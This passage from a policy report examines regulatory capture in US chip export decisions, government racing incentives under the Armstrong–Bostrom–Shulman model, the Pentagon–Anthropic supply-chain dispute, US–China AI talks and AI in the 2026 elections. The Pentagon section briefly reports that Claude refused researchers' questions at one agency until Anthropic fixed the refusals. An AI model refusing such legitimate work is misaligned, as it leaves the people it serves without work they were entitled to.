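- information management, in which companies control what officials get to know (9)

These figures count the interviews in which a channel came up and don't measure how much it changed policy. The researchers also showed interviewees a list of channels before asking which ones mattered, which probably raised the counts. Most interviewees did not think industry had captured American AI policy by then. When developers support a safety law, as some have in California, it is not capture if the law serves the public.

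Three of the four channels appear in the chip case. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met President Trump and lobbied him for months. He also framed the issue as one of making American technology the world's standard. And the Commerce Department had to ask Nvidia for sales records to find out which chips a suspected smuggler had bought.

### The decision to sell H200 chips

In April 2025 the Trump administration began requiring a licence to sell China the H20, a chip Nvidia had weakened to comply with earlier limits. It reversed course three months later. *Nvidia, AMD to restart AI chip sales to China* (Hawkins, 2025) reports that Nvidia announced the change a week after its chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump. On 8 December 2025 Trump said Nvidia could sell the much more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25% going to the US government. The same day, the Justice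 Department announced a case against a network accused of smuggling H200s and similar chips to China, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *DOJ Announces Shutdown Of Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* (2025).

In January 2026 the Commerce Department published a rule that it would consider applications for H200 licences case by case. Previously, it had presumed that it would refuse them. The change clearly favoured Nvidia, which had openly pushed for it. It is harder to show that Nvidia caused the change and that the change went against the public interest.

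Carpenter suggests in ProMarket that one way to define the public interest is to look at the laws Congress has passed. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the government must restrict exports that would harm American security by significantly strengthening another country's military. But it must also consider the effect on the American economy and preserve the country's technological lead, so both sides of the chip export debate can cite the law.

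John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, argued in 2025 that Nvidia's H20 chip was far better than anything Chinese companies could make in quantity. He wanted export limits set just above what China could produce, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators criticize decision to resume Nvidia H20 GPU shipments to China*. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and other officials replied that Chinese companies could already get chips as good as the H20 or better, Shorouk News reports in *لجنة في الكونجرس تنتقد السماح ببيع رقائق إنفيديا للصين*. Their argument is much weaker for the H200, even if it was right about the H20. Tom's Hardware puts the H100, which the H200 improves on, at three to nearly seven times the speed of the H20 in the number formats used for AI.

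Trade talks may also explain the change. In July 2025 the United States wanted rare-earth minerals from China, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the H20 limits "a negotiating chip". Nvidia's rival AMD received the same assurances, which fits a trade deal better than a personal favour to Huang, though it would also fit regulatory capture by the chip industry as a whole. The public evidence of heavy lobbying and a policy that moved the way Nvidia wanted is not enough to establish capture.

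### The licensing records

On 19 November 2026, Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, published the department's licensing data. Companies had asked to send China 3.4 million chips between December 2025 and May 2026, and the department had approved about a quarter of them, 879,868, by 11 May. The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) lists 150,000 for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. These four companies account for 31% of the approved chips, and all are now on the Pentagon's list of companies it links to China's military.

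None of the approved chips had shipped by May. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026) adds that Jeffrey Kessler, the bureau's head, told Mast's committee in July that shipments had begun, but only in very small numbers. Nvidia says the approvals came with "strict conditions and limited volumes", and that it has since stopped sending H200s to China. The Commerce Department says it followed the January rule, which added significant security requirements.

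*Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (Mathur, 2026) reports that several buyers received approval for 75,000 chips from a single supplier, which suggests that the bureau was applying a cap. This gives Nvidia's reply some support, but a cap does not restrict how buyers use the chips. Chris McGuire, a former US official, called the share going to companies on the Pentagon's list "astonishing" and doubted that the department had seriously reviewed the security risk.

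Large approvals also predate this dispute. Up News Info's *Huawei, SMIC suppliers received billions worth of licenses for U.S. goods*, a Reuters report from 2021, describes an earlier release covering November 2020 to April 2021, under both Trump and Biden. Officials approved 69% of applications to supply Huawei and more than 90% of those to supply the chipmaker SMIC, though both companies were on the department's blacklist. A high approval figure is therefore weak evidence of one company's influence. The comparison does not excuse the 2026 approvals, because most of the earlier licences covered goods that were not sensitive, unlike the H200. The department said in 2021 that companies use only about half of their licences.

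### The Megaspeed investigation

Megaspeed is a data centre company in Singapore that grew out of a Chinese gaming and cloud business. It imported billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia equipment into Malaysia, where it was building data centres for customers including the Chinese technology company Alibaba. Serving Chinese customers from Malaysia was legal, but American investigators suspected that some of the chips had gone on to China, which would have been illegal.

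The Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) summarises a joint timeline that the Commerce and Justice departments published in November 2026. Commerce opened the case in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June 2025 American agents and Singaporean police inspected Megaspeed's premises and interviewed its chief executive, and Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. The departments announced no charges against Megaspeed in their statement.

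NDTV Profit's *US Commerce Probe Into Megaspeed Halted After Nvidia Intervened* relays a New York Times account of events that the timeline leaves out. In August 2025, Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, emailed the Commerce agents investigating Megaspeed and said that their superior, Kessler, had allowed him to contact them. The agents refused to meet Nvidia and sent the emails to Kessler, who told them to follow the rules. Some officials feared that the contact had compromised the case. The Justice Department later asked Commerce to pause its work and took over the case.

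No evidence has emerged that Kessler told the agents to share information or change their findings, or that Teter's email caused the transfer. Commerce says it followed proper procedure. Nvidia says it regularly shares what it learns with officials and asks them for guidance. Megaspeed denies illegal transfers and says inspections by Nvidia and by American and Malaysian authorities found no violations.

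The failure to blacklist Megaspeed is harder to explain than the transfer. Companies on the Commerce Department's Entity List cannot receive controlled American goods without a licence, which the department can refuse by default. According to RedState's *Commerce Praises Lutnick While Dodging the Biggest Question in the Nvidia Scandal* (2026), Bessent said in November that four other agencies had wanted Megaspeed on the list for months, but that "Commerce has the pen". The joint statement does not mention the list.

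The delay may have caused harm. Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company* cites a New York Times report that a Malaysian subsidiary of Megaspeed received large shipments of Nvidia chips for eight months after Nvidia's own ban. Nvidia argues that the Commerce Department had permitted the shipments. If so, the department was approving sales to a company it suspected of smuggling.

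The public interest is much clearer here than in the H200 decision, because nobody defends smuggling. Commerce may have paused its own inquiry to protect the criminal case, but that does not explain well why it did not blacklist Megaspeed, which already knew it was under investigation. However, the department added no companies to the blacklist between October 2025 and November 2026. A freeze that broad suggests a larger cause than Nvidia's influence over one case, perhaps the trade truce with China.

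The department finally listed Megaspeed and six related companies on 23 November 2026, ten days after Bessent's complaint and amid intense press coverage of Nvidia's links to Megaspeed. Alibaba, whose Singapore subsidiary was among the seven, called the listing "erroneous", according to Daily Sabah's *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at center of Nvidia crisis*. House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia influenced the department's handling of the case and, according to Lau and colleagues, whether Nvidia holdings associated with Lutnick's family affected his decisions, but neither question has been answered yet.

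A week before the listing, the Commerce Department had issued an interim rule on renting computing power. Chinese companies had been able to use chips they could not buy by renting them in other countries' data centres. MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten* reports that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed the work, so they had evidently stopped waiting for the Commerce Department to act.

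### Capture or a belief about dependence

Officials may have allowed the sales because they thought selling the chips served the United States. On this view, Chinese developers who build on Nvidia's chips and software stay dependent on an American supplier, while those who cannot buy the chips have to turn to Huawei and so fund a competitor's development. Tom's Hardware's *Trump lightens chip bans on China* quotes Huang saying he wanted American AI technology, like the dollar, to be "the global standard". Lutnick made much the same case on television in July 2025, when he spoke of getting Chinese developers addicted to American technology.

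This explanation is hard to separate from capture, because an official can sincerely believe something a company worked hard to convince him of. Evidence helps only if it is more likely under one explanation than the other. Huang would probably have met Trump in either case, so the meeting should not favor either explanation. Suppose an observer starts out thinking the two equally likely, and investigators then find that officials adopted Nvidia's claims about Chinese chips without checking them. If this had a 60% chance of happening under capture and a 20% chance under independent belief, the probability of capture would rise to 75%.

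Internal documents might show whether officials were making the dependence argument before Nvidia did, and whether they asked intelligence agencies how many chips Huawei could produce. It would also matter whether anyone had said in advance what would prove the strategy wrong. An official who believed in it should reconsider if Chinese companies bought the H200 and shifted to Huawei anyway, while a captured official would probably find a new reason to keep approving sales.

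The two explanations also predict different responses to smuggling. Officials who want to keep China dependent through controlled sales should want to stop smuggling, since smuggled chips give Washington no bargaining power. A department captured by Nvidia would be lenient on both licensed sales and smuggling. Slow action on Megaspeed is therefore somewhat better evidence of capture than the H200 licences, though a truce or a lack of staff could also explain it. Democrats take control of both chambers in January and have promised investigations, so some of the documents may become public.

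### What compute-based safety plans inherit

Many AI safety proposals rely on controlling computing power, for instance to cut off a reckless developer or verify a treaty. The bureau is the obvious agency to run such controls, as Khan noted, but its problems would also affect any plan that relies on it.

The Commerce Department bureau that licenses chip exports is short of staff. In August 2025 it had its worst backlog of licence applications in more than 30 years, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia H20 GPUs reportedly caught up in U.S. Commerce Department's worst export...*. Experienced officials had left under pressure to retire, and posts were vacant in its export control offices in China. The bureau relies on officers stationed abroad to check that chips are where the buyer said they would be. If the chips approved by May 2026 came eight to a server, they would fill about 110,000 servers,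 and an officer who checked 100 each working day would need more than four years to check them all. Officers can inspect a sample instead, but smugglers can stage what the officers see. In the case announced in December 2025, prosecutors said one defendant had helped organise sham inspections.

The new rule on rented computing adds to this work. It requires a licence when a supplier knows that a data centre will provide computing above a set limit, or will serve companies based in Macau or in countries under an American arms embargo, including China. The limit is 12 million on a scale that totals the chips' processing power, or roughly 760 H200s. It also covers linked data centres, so somebody has to find out which ones are linked, which is hard when the owners use subsidiaries in several countries, as Megaspeed did. Safety rules that apply above a certain amount of computing would present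 the same problem.

The bureau also depends on the industry for information. Nvidia has promised to make some overseas cloud companies verify where its chips are. This would help, and Nvidia is better placed to do it than any government. But if the bureau relies on Nvidia to report where the chips are, it cannot easily tell when Nvidia is wrong.

The bureau's monitoring flagged Megaspeed in 2024, so more staff alone would not have solved the case. The delay came afterwards, in a department that had the legal authority to act but did not use it. The same department had forced Anthropic's models offline within two days of a phone call. A safety plan that gives one department sole control over chips would be exposed to the same changes in political will.

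Congress could reduce that exposure by limiting the department's discretion. A bill from Senator Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, would require the department to decide on Megaspeed within 30 days, and Congress could set a similar deadline for any company that several agencies want on the list. The AI OVERWATCH Act would go further and permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China. A ban would leave companies with fewer decisions to lobby officials about, but it could not adjust as Chinese chips improve. Moolenaar's moving standard could adjust, provided the bureau had enough experts to judge what China can make and enough independence to report it.

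## Governments that are themselves racing

The United States restricts chip sales to China mainly to keep American AI developers ahead. The same aim gives the US government a reason not to slow those developers down, even when one of their models looks dangerous, because halting a release would help their Chinese rivals. China's leaders want their own companies to catch up, so they have a similar reason not to halt releases.

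A government's desire to win the AI race can weaken regulation even without lobbying. Honest, expert officials who are free of company influence may still let a risky model through because they think losing the race would be worse than an accident.

### A model of the race

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman analysed this reasoning in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), using a mathematical model of several teams competing to build a transformative AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Safety takes time, so the team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

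A team scores 1 if it wins safely and 1 − e if a rival does, where e measures enmity. Every team scores 0 in a disaster. A team with e = 0 doesn't mind who wins, while one with e = 1 regards a rival's safe victory as no better than a disaster.

When n teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, they all settle on the same level of safety:

s = μ / (n × e)

or on full safety if the formula gives more than 1. Extra teams reduce safety because a shortcut costs a team something only if that team wins. With many rivals it seldom wins, so it has less reason to be careful.

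When every team knows every capability, only the gap between the top two matters. The leader chooses

s = lead / e

again up to a maximum of 1. If it were any more careful, the runner-up would do better by overtaking it with a less safe system. The table applies both formulas with μ = 1, and the last column averages over all possible leads.

| Teams | Enmity | Chance of disaster if teams know no capabilities | Chance of disaster if teams know all capabilities |
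|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 4 | 0.5 | 50% | 61% |
| 4 | 1 | 75% | 80% |

More teams and greater enmity both raise the danger. Information about each other also raises it, because teams in a close race learn that it is close and cut safety to stay in it. The danger falls as μ, the importance of skill relative to shortcuts, increases. With μ = 2, two hostile teams that know nothing about each other would take full care.

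The percentages are not forecasts. The model has one race, one winner and no agreements between teams, whereas real developers compete over many releases and can sometimes sell a product because it is safer. But it clearly explains why a team might risk a disaster it fears.

### What changes when the regulator is a racer

A regulator with power over every team could require full safety (s = 1) from all of them, and the most skilled team would then win safely. No national government has that power. If a government imposes full safety on its own leading developer while a foreign rival chooses a lower level, the home developer stays ahead only if its lead in skill exceeds the amount of safety the rival has given up.

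A government that dislikes a foreign victory as much as its developer does will choose the same level of safety, so its regulation changes nothing. A government that dislikes it more can make the race more dangerous. Suppose two companies in rival countries each have an enmity of 0.5, and one has a known lead of 0.4. The leader chooses a safety level of 0.8, which leaves a 20% chance of disaster. If their governments take over the decisions with an enmity of 0.8, the leader chooses a safety level of only 0.5, and the chance of disaster rises to 50%.

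Even a racing government can do some good by stopping its own developers from racing each other. If two countries with two developers each did this, there would be two teams instead of four. At full enmity and without information, the chance of disaster would fall from 75% to 50%. The government would also suffer in a disaster, so it has some reason to care about safety, but it has no reason to accept a delay that its rival does not share.

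### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In early 2026, the US government pressed Anthropic to give up safety limits it had set for itself. The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, had been using the company's Claude models since March 2025 under a special usage policy. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the department that July. In September, during talks about putting Claude on the department's GenAI.mil platform, officials insisted on access for all lawful uses.

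Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The talks collapsed around the end of February 2026, just before the American war with Iran. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the company "cannot in good conscience accede to" the demand for unrestricted access. On 3 March Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. The label, which officials had traditionally applied to suppliers linked to foreign adversaries, barred defence contractors from using Anthropic's technology in Pentagon work.

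Amodei accepts that the military, not a company, must make operational decisions. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting* quotes him as saying the two exceptions concerned "high-level usage areas". He argued that today's models are not reliable enough to control autonomous weapons. Anthropic says the government punished it for saying so publicly.

The Pentagon argued that it could not depend on a supplier that might object in the middle of a war. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) summarises the Pentagon's evidence. Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had said a potential operation would break its terms of use. Officials feared that people could die if the model refused to cooperate during active operations.

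The Pentagon has a strong democratic argument, since voters can remove a government but not a software company. But it could have acted on that argument by ending the contract and buying from another company. The label went further by also affecting Anthropic's business with defence contractors. Anthropic says it has lost billions of dollars in business, which gives other developers a reason to hesitate before refusing a similar demand.

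The dispute fits the racing model only loosely. Anthropic's two limits concerned how the military used Claude, and dropping them would not have produced the next model any sooner. Three months later, the same administration took Fable 5 offline over weak safeguards. Both decisions make sense if Washington mainly wanted an advantage over rivals, because it would then want fewer limits on its own use and tighter limits on foreigners. They also make sense if it simply wanted to control an uncooperative company.

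### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts. On 27 August 2026, a federal judge in California struck down the first and issued a permanent injunction against it. Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, reports that the judge found no meaningful threat to national security and called the designation "unlawful retaliation".

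The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the second designation on 25 September by two votes to one. Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao formed the majority and Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

The outcomes differ partly because the statute in the California case concerns the risk that an "adversary" will compromise a system, while the one in the Washington case, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, covers "any person" who might sabotage or otherwise manipulate it. The majority decided that a supplier's motives were irrelevant under the second law. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the model after deployment, and that Anthropic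 had fixed the refusals. The majority considered it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates.

The courts also disagreed about why the Pentagon acted. The California judge found that it was retaliating for Anthropic's public statements, while the majority in Washington found that it acted because the company refused to accept a contract term. The majority acknowledged that the department had skipped a legally required procedure before the designation, but considered the error harmless (Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*).

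The second designation remains in force, so the Pentagon can still order contractors to remove Anthropic's products. On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing by the same panel or the full court. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, the full court had not announced a decision, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, wrote that it would probably take the case. The full court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

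National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that, after the ruling, agencies could use the law against any American supplier whose restrictions conflict with what the government wants to do. If the decision stands, a developer could lose its defence business for building firm safety limits into a product for the military.

### American policy and the China argument

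The administration had set out its priorities well before the dispute. In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". A month later, NIST told partner scientists to remove "AI safety" from the skills it expected of them, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?* The White House's AI Action Plan, released in July, called AI "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage" (quoted in Kraus 2025, *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*). The plan addressed some risks but also stated that too many international efforts had promoted burdensome rules.

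President Trump kept to this line after the incidents of 2026. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that on 26 September, the day after a summit with Xi Jinping in Washington, he said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes". In November he told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI", his preferred abbreviation for "super intelligence". He added that the technology had "some bad elements" that needed care. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* cites a Fox News report from the same day in which Trump said that both he and Xi wanted regulations. He may have meant rules that the two governments choose for themselves, but he has not said what the rules would contain.

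On 4 October Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new Super Intelligence Force, Gizmodo reported. An intelligence chief can obtain classified evidence about dangerous models that a civilian testing institute might never see. But much of his work is watching foreign rivals, so he may notice the risks of moving too slowly sooner than the risks of moving too fast. The president can also dismiss him at will, so the appointment adds more technical capacity than independence.

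The administration's main argument is that falling behind China would be more dangerous than moving fast. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that a technological lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models already being used in cyberattacks, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. McBride and Thierer (2025) argue more broadly in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties* that global AI safety depends more on continued American leadership than on new treaties. If an authoritarian government built the most powerful systems first, other countries might have no say in how it used them.

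The racing model partly supports this argument, because a leader with a larger lead can take more precautions without falling behind. But the lead makes the world safer only if the leader uses it for safety instead of trying to extend it. In the same interview, Bessent said that Chinese chipmakers were "probably many years behind". If he is right, the United States could delay a dangerous model by a few months and still be ahead. The case against slowing down at all is strongest when the race is close, which is also when disaster is most likely in the model.

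### The G7's change of emphasis

Other democracies have moved from warning about AI to competing in it. In 2023 the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, drew up a voluntary code of conduct that called for testing AI models for biological threats and the ability to copy themselves. The G7 leaders' 2025 *Statement on AI for Prosperity* doesn't contain the word "safety". Kraus notes that in the statement the leaders worried mainly about strain on power grids and people missing out on the technology.

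A missing word is weak evidence of a change in policy, and several G7 governments still fund testing institutes. But the trend also appears elsewhere. Reddy (2026), in *Why AI Governance Keeps Prioritising Speed Over Safety*, cites a report in which the Indian think tank Takshashila found that every major power had put innovation ahead of safety. Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung's *AI deregulation sweeps both sides of the Atlantic* (2026) describes the United States and the EU as competing for investment by loosening their rules.

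France changed course before Trump returned to office, so American pressure does not fully explain the shift. In 2022 France proposed extending the EU's AI Act to general-purpose models. About 18 months later it joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding rules for them. In between, ChatGPT had appeared and a French start-up, Mistral, had raised €105 million. Mistral co-founder Cédric O, a former digital minister and founding member of President Macron's party, warned that the costs of the Act "could kill Mistral". France's view of regulation thus changed at about the time it became a competitor. Lobbying probably contributed too, so this case does not show how much of the change was due to racing.

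### China's rules and ambitions

China has had binding rules on generative AI since August 2023, before the EU's AI Act or any of the American state laws on frontier developers. A company that offers a chatbot to the Chinese public generally has to complete a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The regulator can therefore keep a model off the market, a power that no American agency clearly has. Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated content.

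The Chinese rules concentrate on the content that models produce for the public, especially about politics. The 2023 measures exempt models that a company develops but does not offer to the public, so they would do little about an accident inside a laboratory. American and European rules have similar gaps.

Beijing also wants to win the AI race. China Media Project notes that the government's first comprehensive AI plan, in 2017, listed a stronger international position as the main benefit, ahead of security and growth. A year later Xi called AI a "strategic lever" in global competition. His recent speeches put more weight on cooperation. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* quotes him telling a Shanghai conference in July 2026 that AI "should not be a solo performance by a single country". He has promoted open-source models to developing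 countries as an alternative to expensive Western ones. These models may help those countries, but they would also spread Chinese technology, and nobody can withdraw a dangerous model once its weights are public.

Some influential people in China take catastrophic risks seriously. In 2025 a group of them helped set up the China AI Safety and Development Association, which the Carnegie Endowment (2025) called a significant victory for people who had long warned of such risks. But Carnegie left open how much influence the association would have on a government focused on development.

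People outside the Chinese government have few ways to restrain it. Lawfare observes that courts, journalists and civil society groups help shape AI policy in the United States but have little say in China. Anthropic sued the Pentagon and won one of its two cases, but a Chinese company would have much less chance of defying its own military in court.

Governments that are themselves racing are a problem for treaties that depend on independent national regulators. *A Narrow Path*, a proposal from the campaign group ControlAI, would give each country a regulator with "adequate independence from political decision-making" and the power to shut down projects. Critics reply that Chinese agencies answer to the Communist Party and tend to enforce rules in bursts, when Party leaders want results. Local officials may also be unreliable, because Beijing rewards them for economic growth. During a clean-air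 campaign between 2013 and 2017, officials in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions until the central government sent its own inspectors.

The critics want a treaty to require competence and outside verification instead. They cite China's civil nuclear industry, whose regulators also belong to Party-led ministries but have a good technical reputation and work with inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency. The comparison is limited because inspectors can weigh uranium, while a developer can copy a model's weights onto another machine in minutes. Still, these requirements would improve a treaty with any country. China would have little reason to rely on an American regulator's independence either, after the White House told its own testing institute to stop publishing.

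### The US–China dialogue

American and Chinese officials met for AI talks in Geneva under President Biden, as Kraus notes. The Trump administration opened a new dialogue with Beijing in 2026 while the two countries continued to compete. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that Bessent proposed the system to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September and that the two sides kept chip controls out of the discussion. China's commerce ministry called this the first AI dialogue within the two countries' regular trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

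During Xi's state visit later that week, he and Trump agreed to continue the dialogue and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents (Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026)). Such a channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If American AI agents accidentally broke into a Chinese power grid, Washington would need a quick and credible way to explain that it had not ordered an attack.

Its value depends on details that neither government has published. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the investor Stephen Wu, who asked how the text defines an "incident" and who would answer at each end. Chinese officials seem to have similar questions. 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, says the matters to settle in November included what counts as a serious loss of control, how quickly each side must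 report one, and what happens if it doesn't.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that none of the written statements released after the talks mention this agreement, so for now the only source for it is one American official's account. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News, in *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, gave 27 November as the date of the next AI dialogue, but it is unclear whether that meeting took place. The two presidents expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Florida.

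The trade setting gives the AI dialogue senior attention but also ties it to other disputes. When Washington tightened its chip rules in mid-November, Beijing accused it of breaking the leaders' understandings and threatened countermeasures. The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* reports that Beijing then extended its pause on restricting exports of critical minerals to the United States. This is a modest sign that the relationship can survive some conflict, though a worse dispute might halt the AI talks.

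Even if both leaders want the dialogue to succeed, officials have to carry it out. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that without agencies able to evaluate models and set thresholds, the leaders' support "produces a channel rather than a process". The American testing institute, with its small budget and three heads in four months, is poorly equipped for that work.

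The two sides also need to be careful about what they share, because in the racing model, knowing a rival's capability raises the danger. Comparing test results would reveal who is ahead, but they could share accident reports and testing methods without revealing this. Bessent has spoken of exchanging "best practices" for testing before release, which could also avoid revealing who is ahead.

### Rivals that limited weapons

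Competing governments have sometimes restrained themselves. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* acknowledges that the statement was brief and non-binding, but says it went further than anything the two governments had agreed on other shared problems in fifteen years.

The Cold War offers stronger examples. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where other countries could detect them. They did not ban underground tests, partly because the two superpowers could not agree on inspections. In 1972 they froze their numbers of long-range missile launchers, which each could count by satellite. The agreement did not cap warheads, so both sides put more of them on each missile.

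A third agreement, also from 1972, banned biological weapons but included no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its programme. The Soviet government had no independent regulator in any of these cases, yet it generally kept to the limits that its rival could check. This supports the view that a treaty with China should rely on verification.

These governments accepted limits that applied to both sides and left them free to compete in other ways. A rule about nuclear launch decisions is similar, since it doesn't hinder either country much in the AI race. A limit on training more powerful models would hinder both far more and be harder to check, because satellite images can show a large data centre but not what its chips are computing.

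## Public opinion, party division and the 2026 American elections

Voters can push a government to regulate AI even when its leaders would rather race to develop it. Most Americans have been uneasy about AI since at least 2023, but for three years their unease had little effect on Congress. In November 2026, voters gave Democrats control of both chambers after the first national campaign in which AI was a prominent issue.

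### Support and salience

A poll usually shows which side of a question people take. Salience is how much weight they give the question when they vote, and it often matters more to a legislator than which side they take. Suppose 300,000 people vote in a district, where 80% favour compulsory testing of AI models and 20% oppose it. If 1% of the supporters and 10% of the opponents would change their vote over the issue, a representative loses 6,000 votes by backing testing and only 2,400 by opposing it. If the supporters' share rises to 5% while opinion on testing stays the same, the representative loses 12,000 votes by opposing it.

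After the Sandy Hook school shooting, for example, polls found that about nine in ten Americans favoured wider background checks on gun buyers. In April 2013 the Senate voted 54 to 46 for them, but they needed 60 votes to pass. Opponents of gun control were fewer, but senators expected them to remember the vote at the next election.

Support for AI regulation has been similarly broad. In spring 2025 Gallup asked 3,128 adults whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed development. Eighty per cent said yes, including 88% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans.

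### Whether the parties have moved apart

The Pew Research Center has repeatedly asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The share who were more concerned than excited rose from 37% in November 2021 (10,260 people surveyed) to 52% in the summer of 2023 (11,201 people), after ChatGPT appeared, and was 50% in June 2025 (5,023 people).

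In 2021, 45% of Republicans were worried about AI, compared with 31% of Democrats. By 2025 the shares were nearly equal, at 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats, mostly because more Democrats had become worried. The parties differed more in their trust in regulation. In another Pew survey from 2025, 54% of Republicans trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, compared with 36% of Democrats. Who was president may explain that gap more than views about AI do.

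The exit polls of November 2026 suggest that ordinary Republicans and Democrats were still fairly close on at least one question. According to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), most Republicans opposed having a data centre built in their area, even as they voted mainly for Republican candidates. These polls do not extend Pew's series, because they used different questions and covered only people who had voted.

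The politicians had moved further apart than their voters. Merchant (2026), in *A generative election*, quotes a Semafor report that Democrats in more than 130 federal and gubernatorial races ran advertisements against technology companies or data centres. President Trump backed the data centres. Some Republicans tried to change sides late in the campaign, including Governor Greg Abbott of Texas, who lost his election. Abbott had wanted his state to be the "epicenter of AI development" but then announced a halt to new data centre permits. Nazzaro and Frazin, in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, report that the advocacy group Public Citizen found the state still issuing some.

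### The November results

By 1 December Democrats had won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and the Senate by 56 to 44, according to Lau and colleagues. NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026) lists seven Senate seats that changed hands on election night, in North Carolina, South Carolina, Ohio, Texas, Kansas, Iowa and Maine, which gave the party 54 seats. The Alaska and Mississippi races were still undecided the next morning, and Democrats must have won both to reach 56.

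Democrats also took six governorships from Republicans, which gave them 30 of the 50. International Business Times' *Democrats Flip House and Senate in 2026 Midterms* (2026) lists Texas, Georgia, Iowa, Ohio and Nevada among the gains. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reports that the winners in Texas, Ohio and Georgia had campaigned for tough treatment of data centres. The new governor of Texas, Gina Hinojosa, has promised a moratorium on building them. Texas accounts for about a quarter of the data centre capacity due to open in the United States by 2030, so her decision will affect AI developers far outside the state.

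In NBC's exit poll, 23% of voters called AI and data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a "major" factor. The combined 56% would have been surprising two years earlier, but it probably overstates the issue's salience, because people who rate issues one at a time can call any number of them major, while a ranking forces them to choose. When a Marquette University poll asked Wisconsin voters about their top concerns, data centres came below the cost of living, immigration and the economy, according to The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*. NPR also describes the cost of living and public corruption as the campaign's main themes. The Democrats would probably have won without AI as an issue, though perhaps not everywhere they did.

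### Data centres and catastrophic risk

NBC's question has another weakness as a measure of concern about AI safety. NBC asked about AI and data centres together, so a voter angry about an electricity bill could give the same answer as one afraid of losing control of AI.

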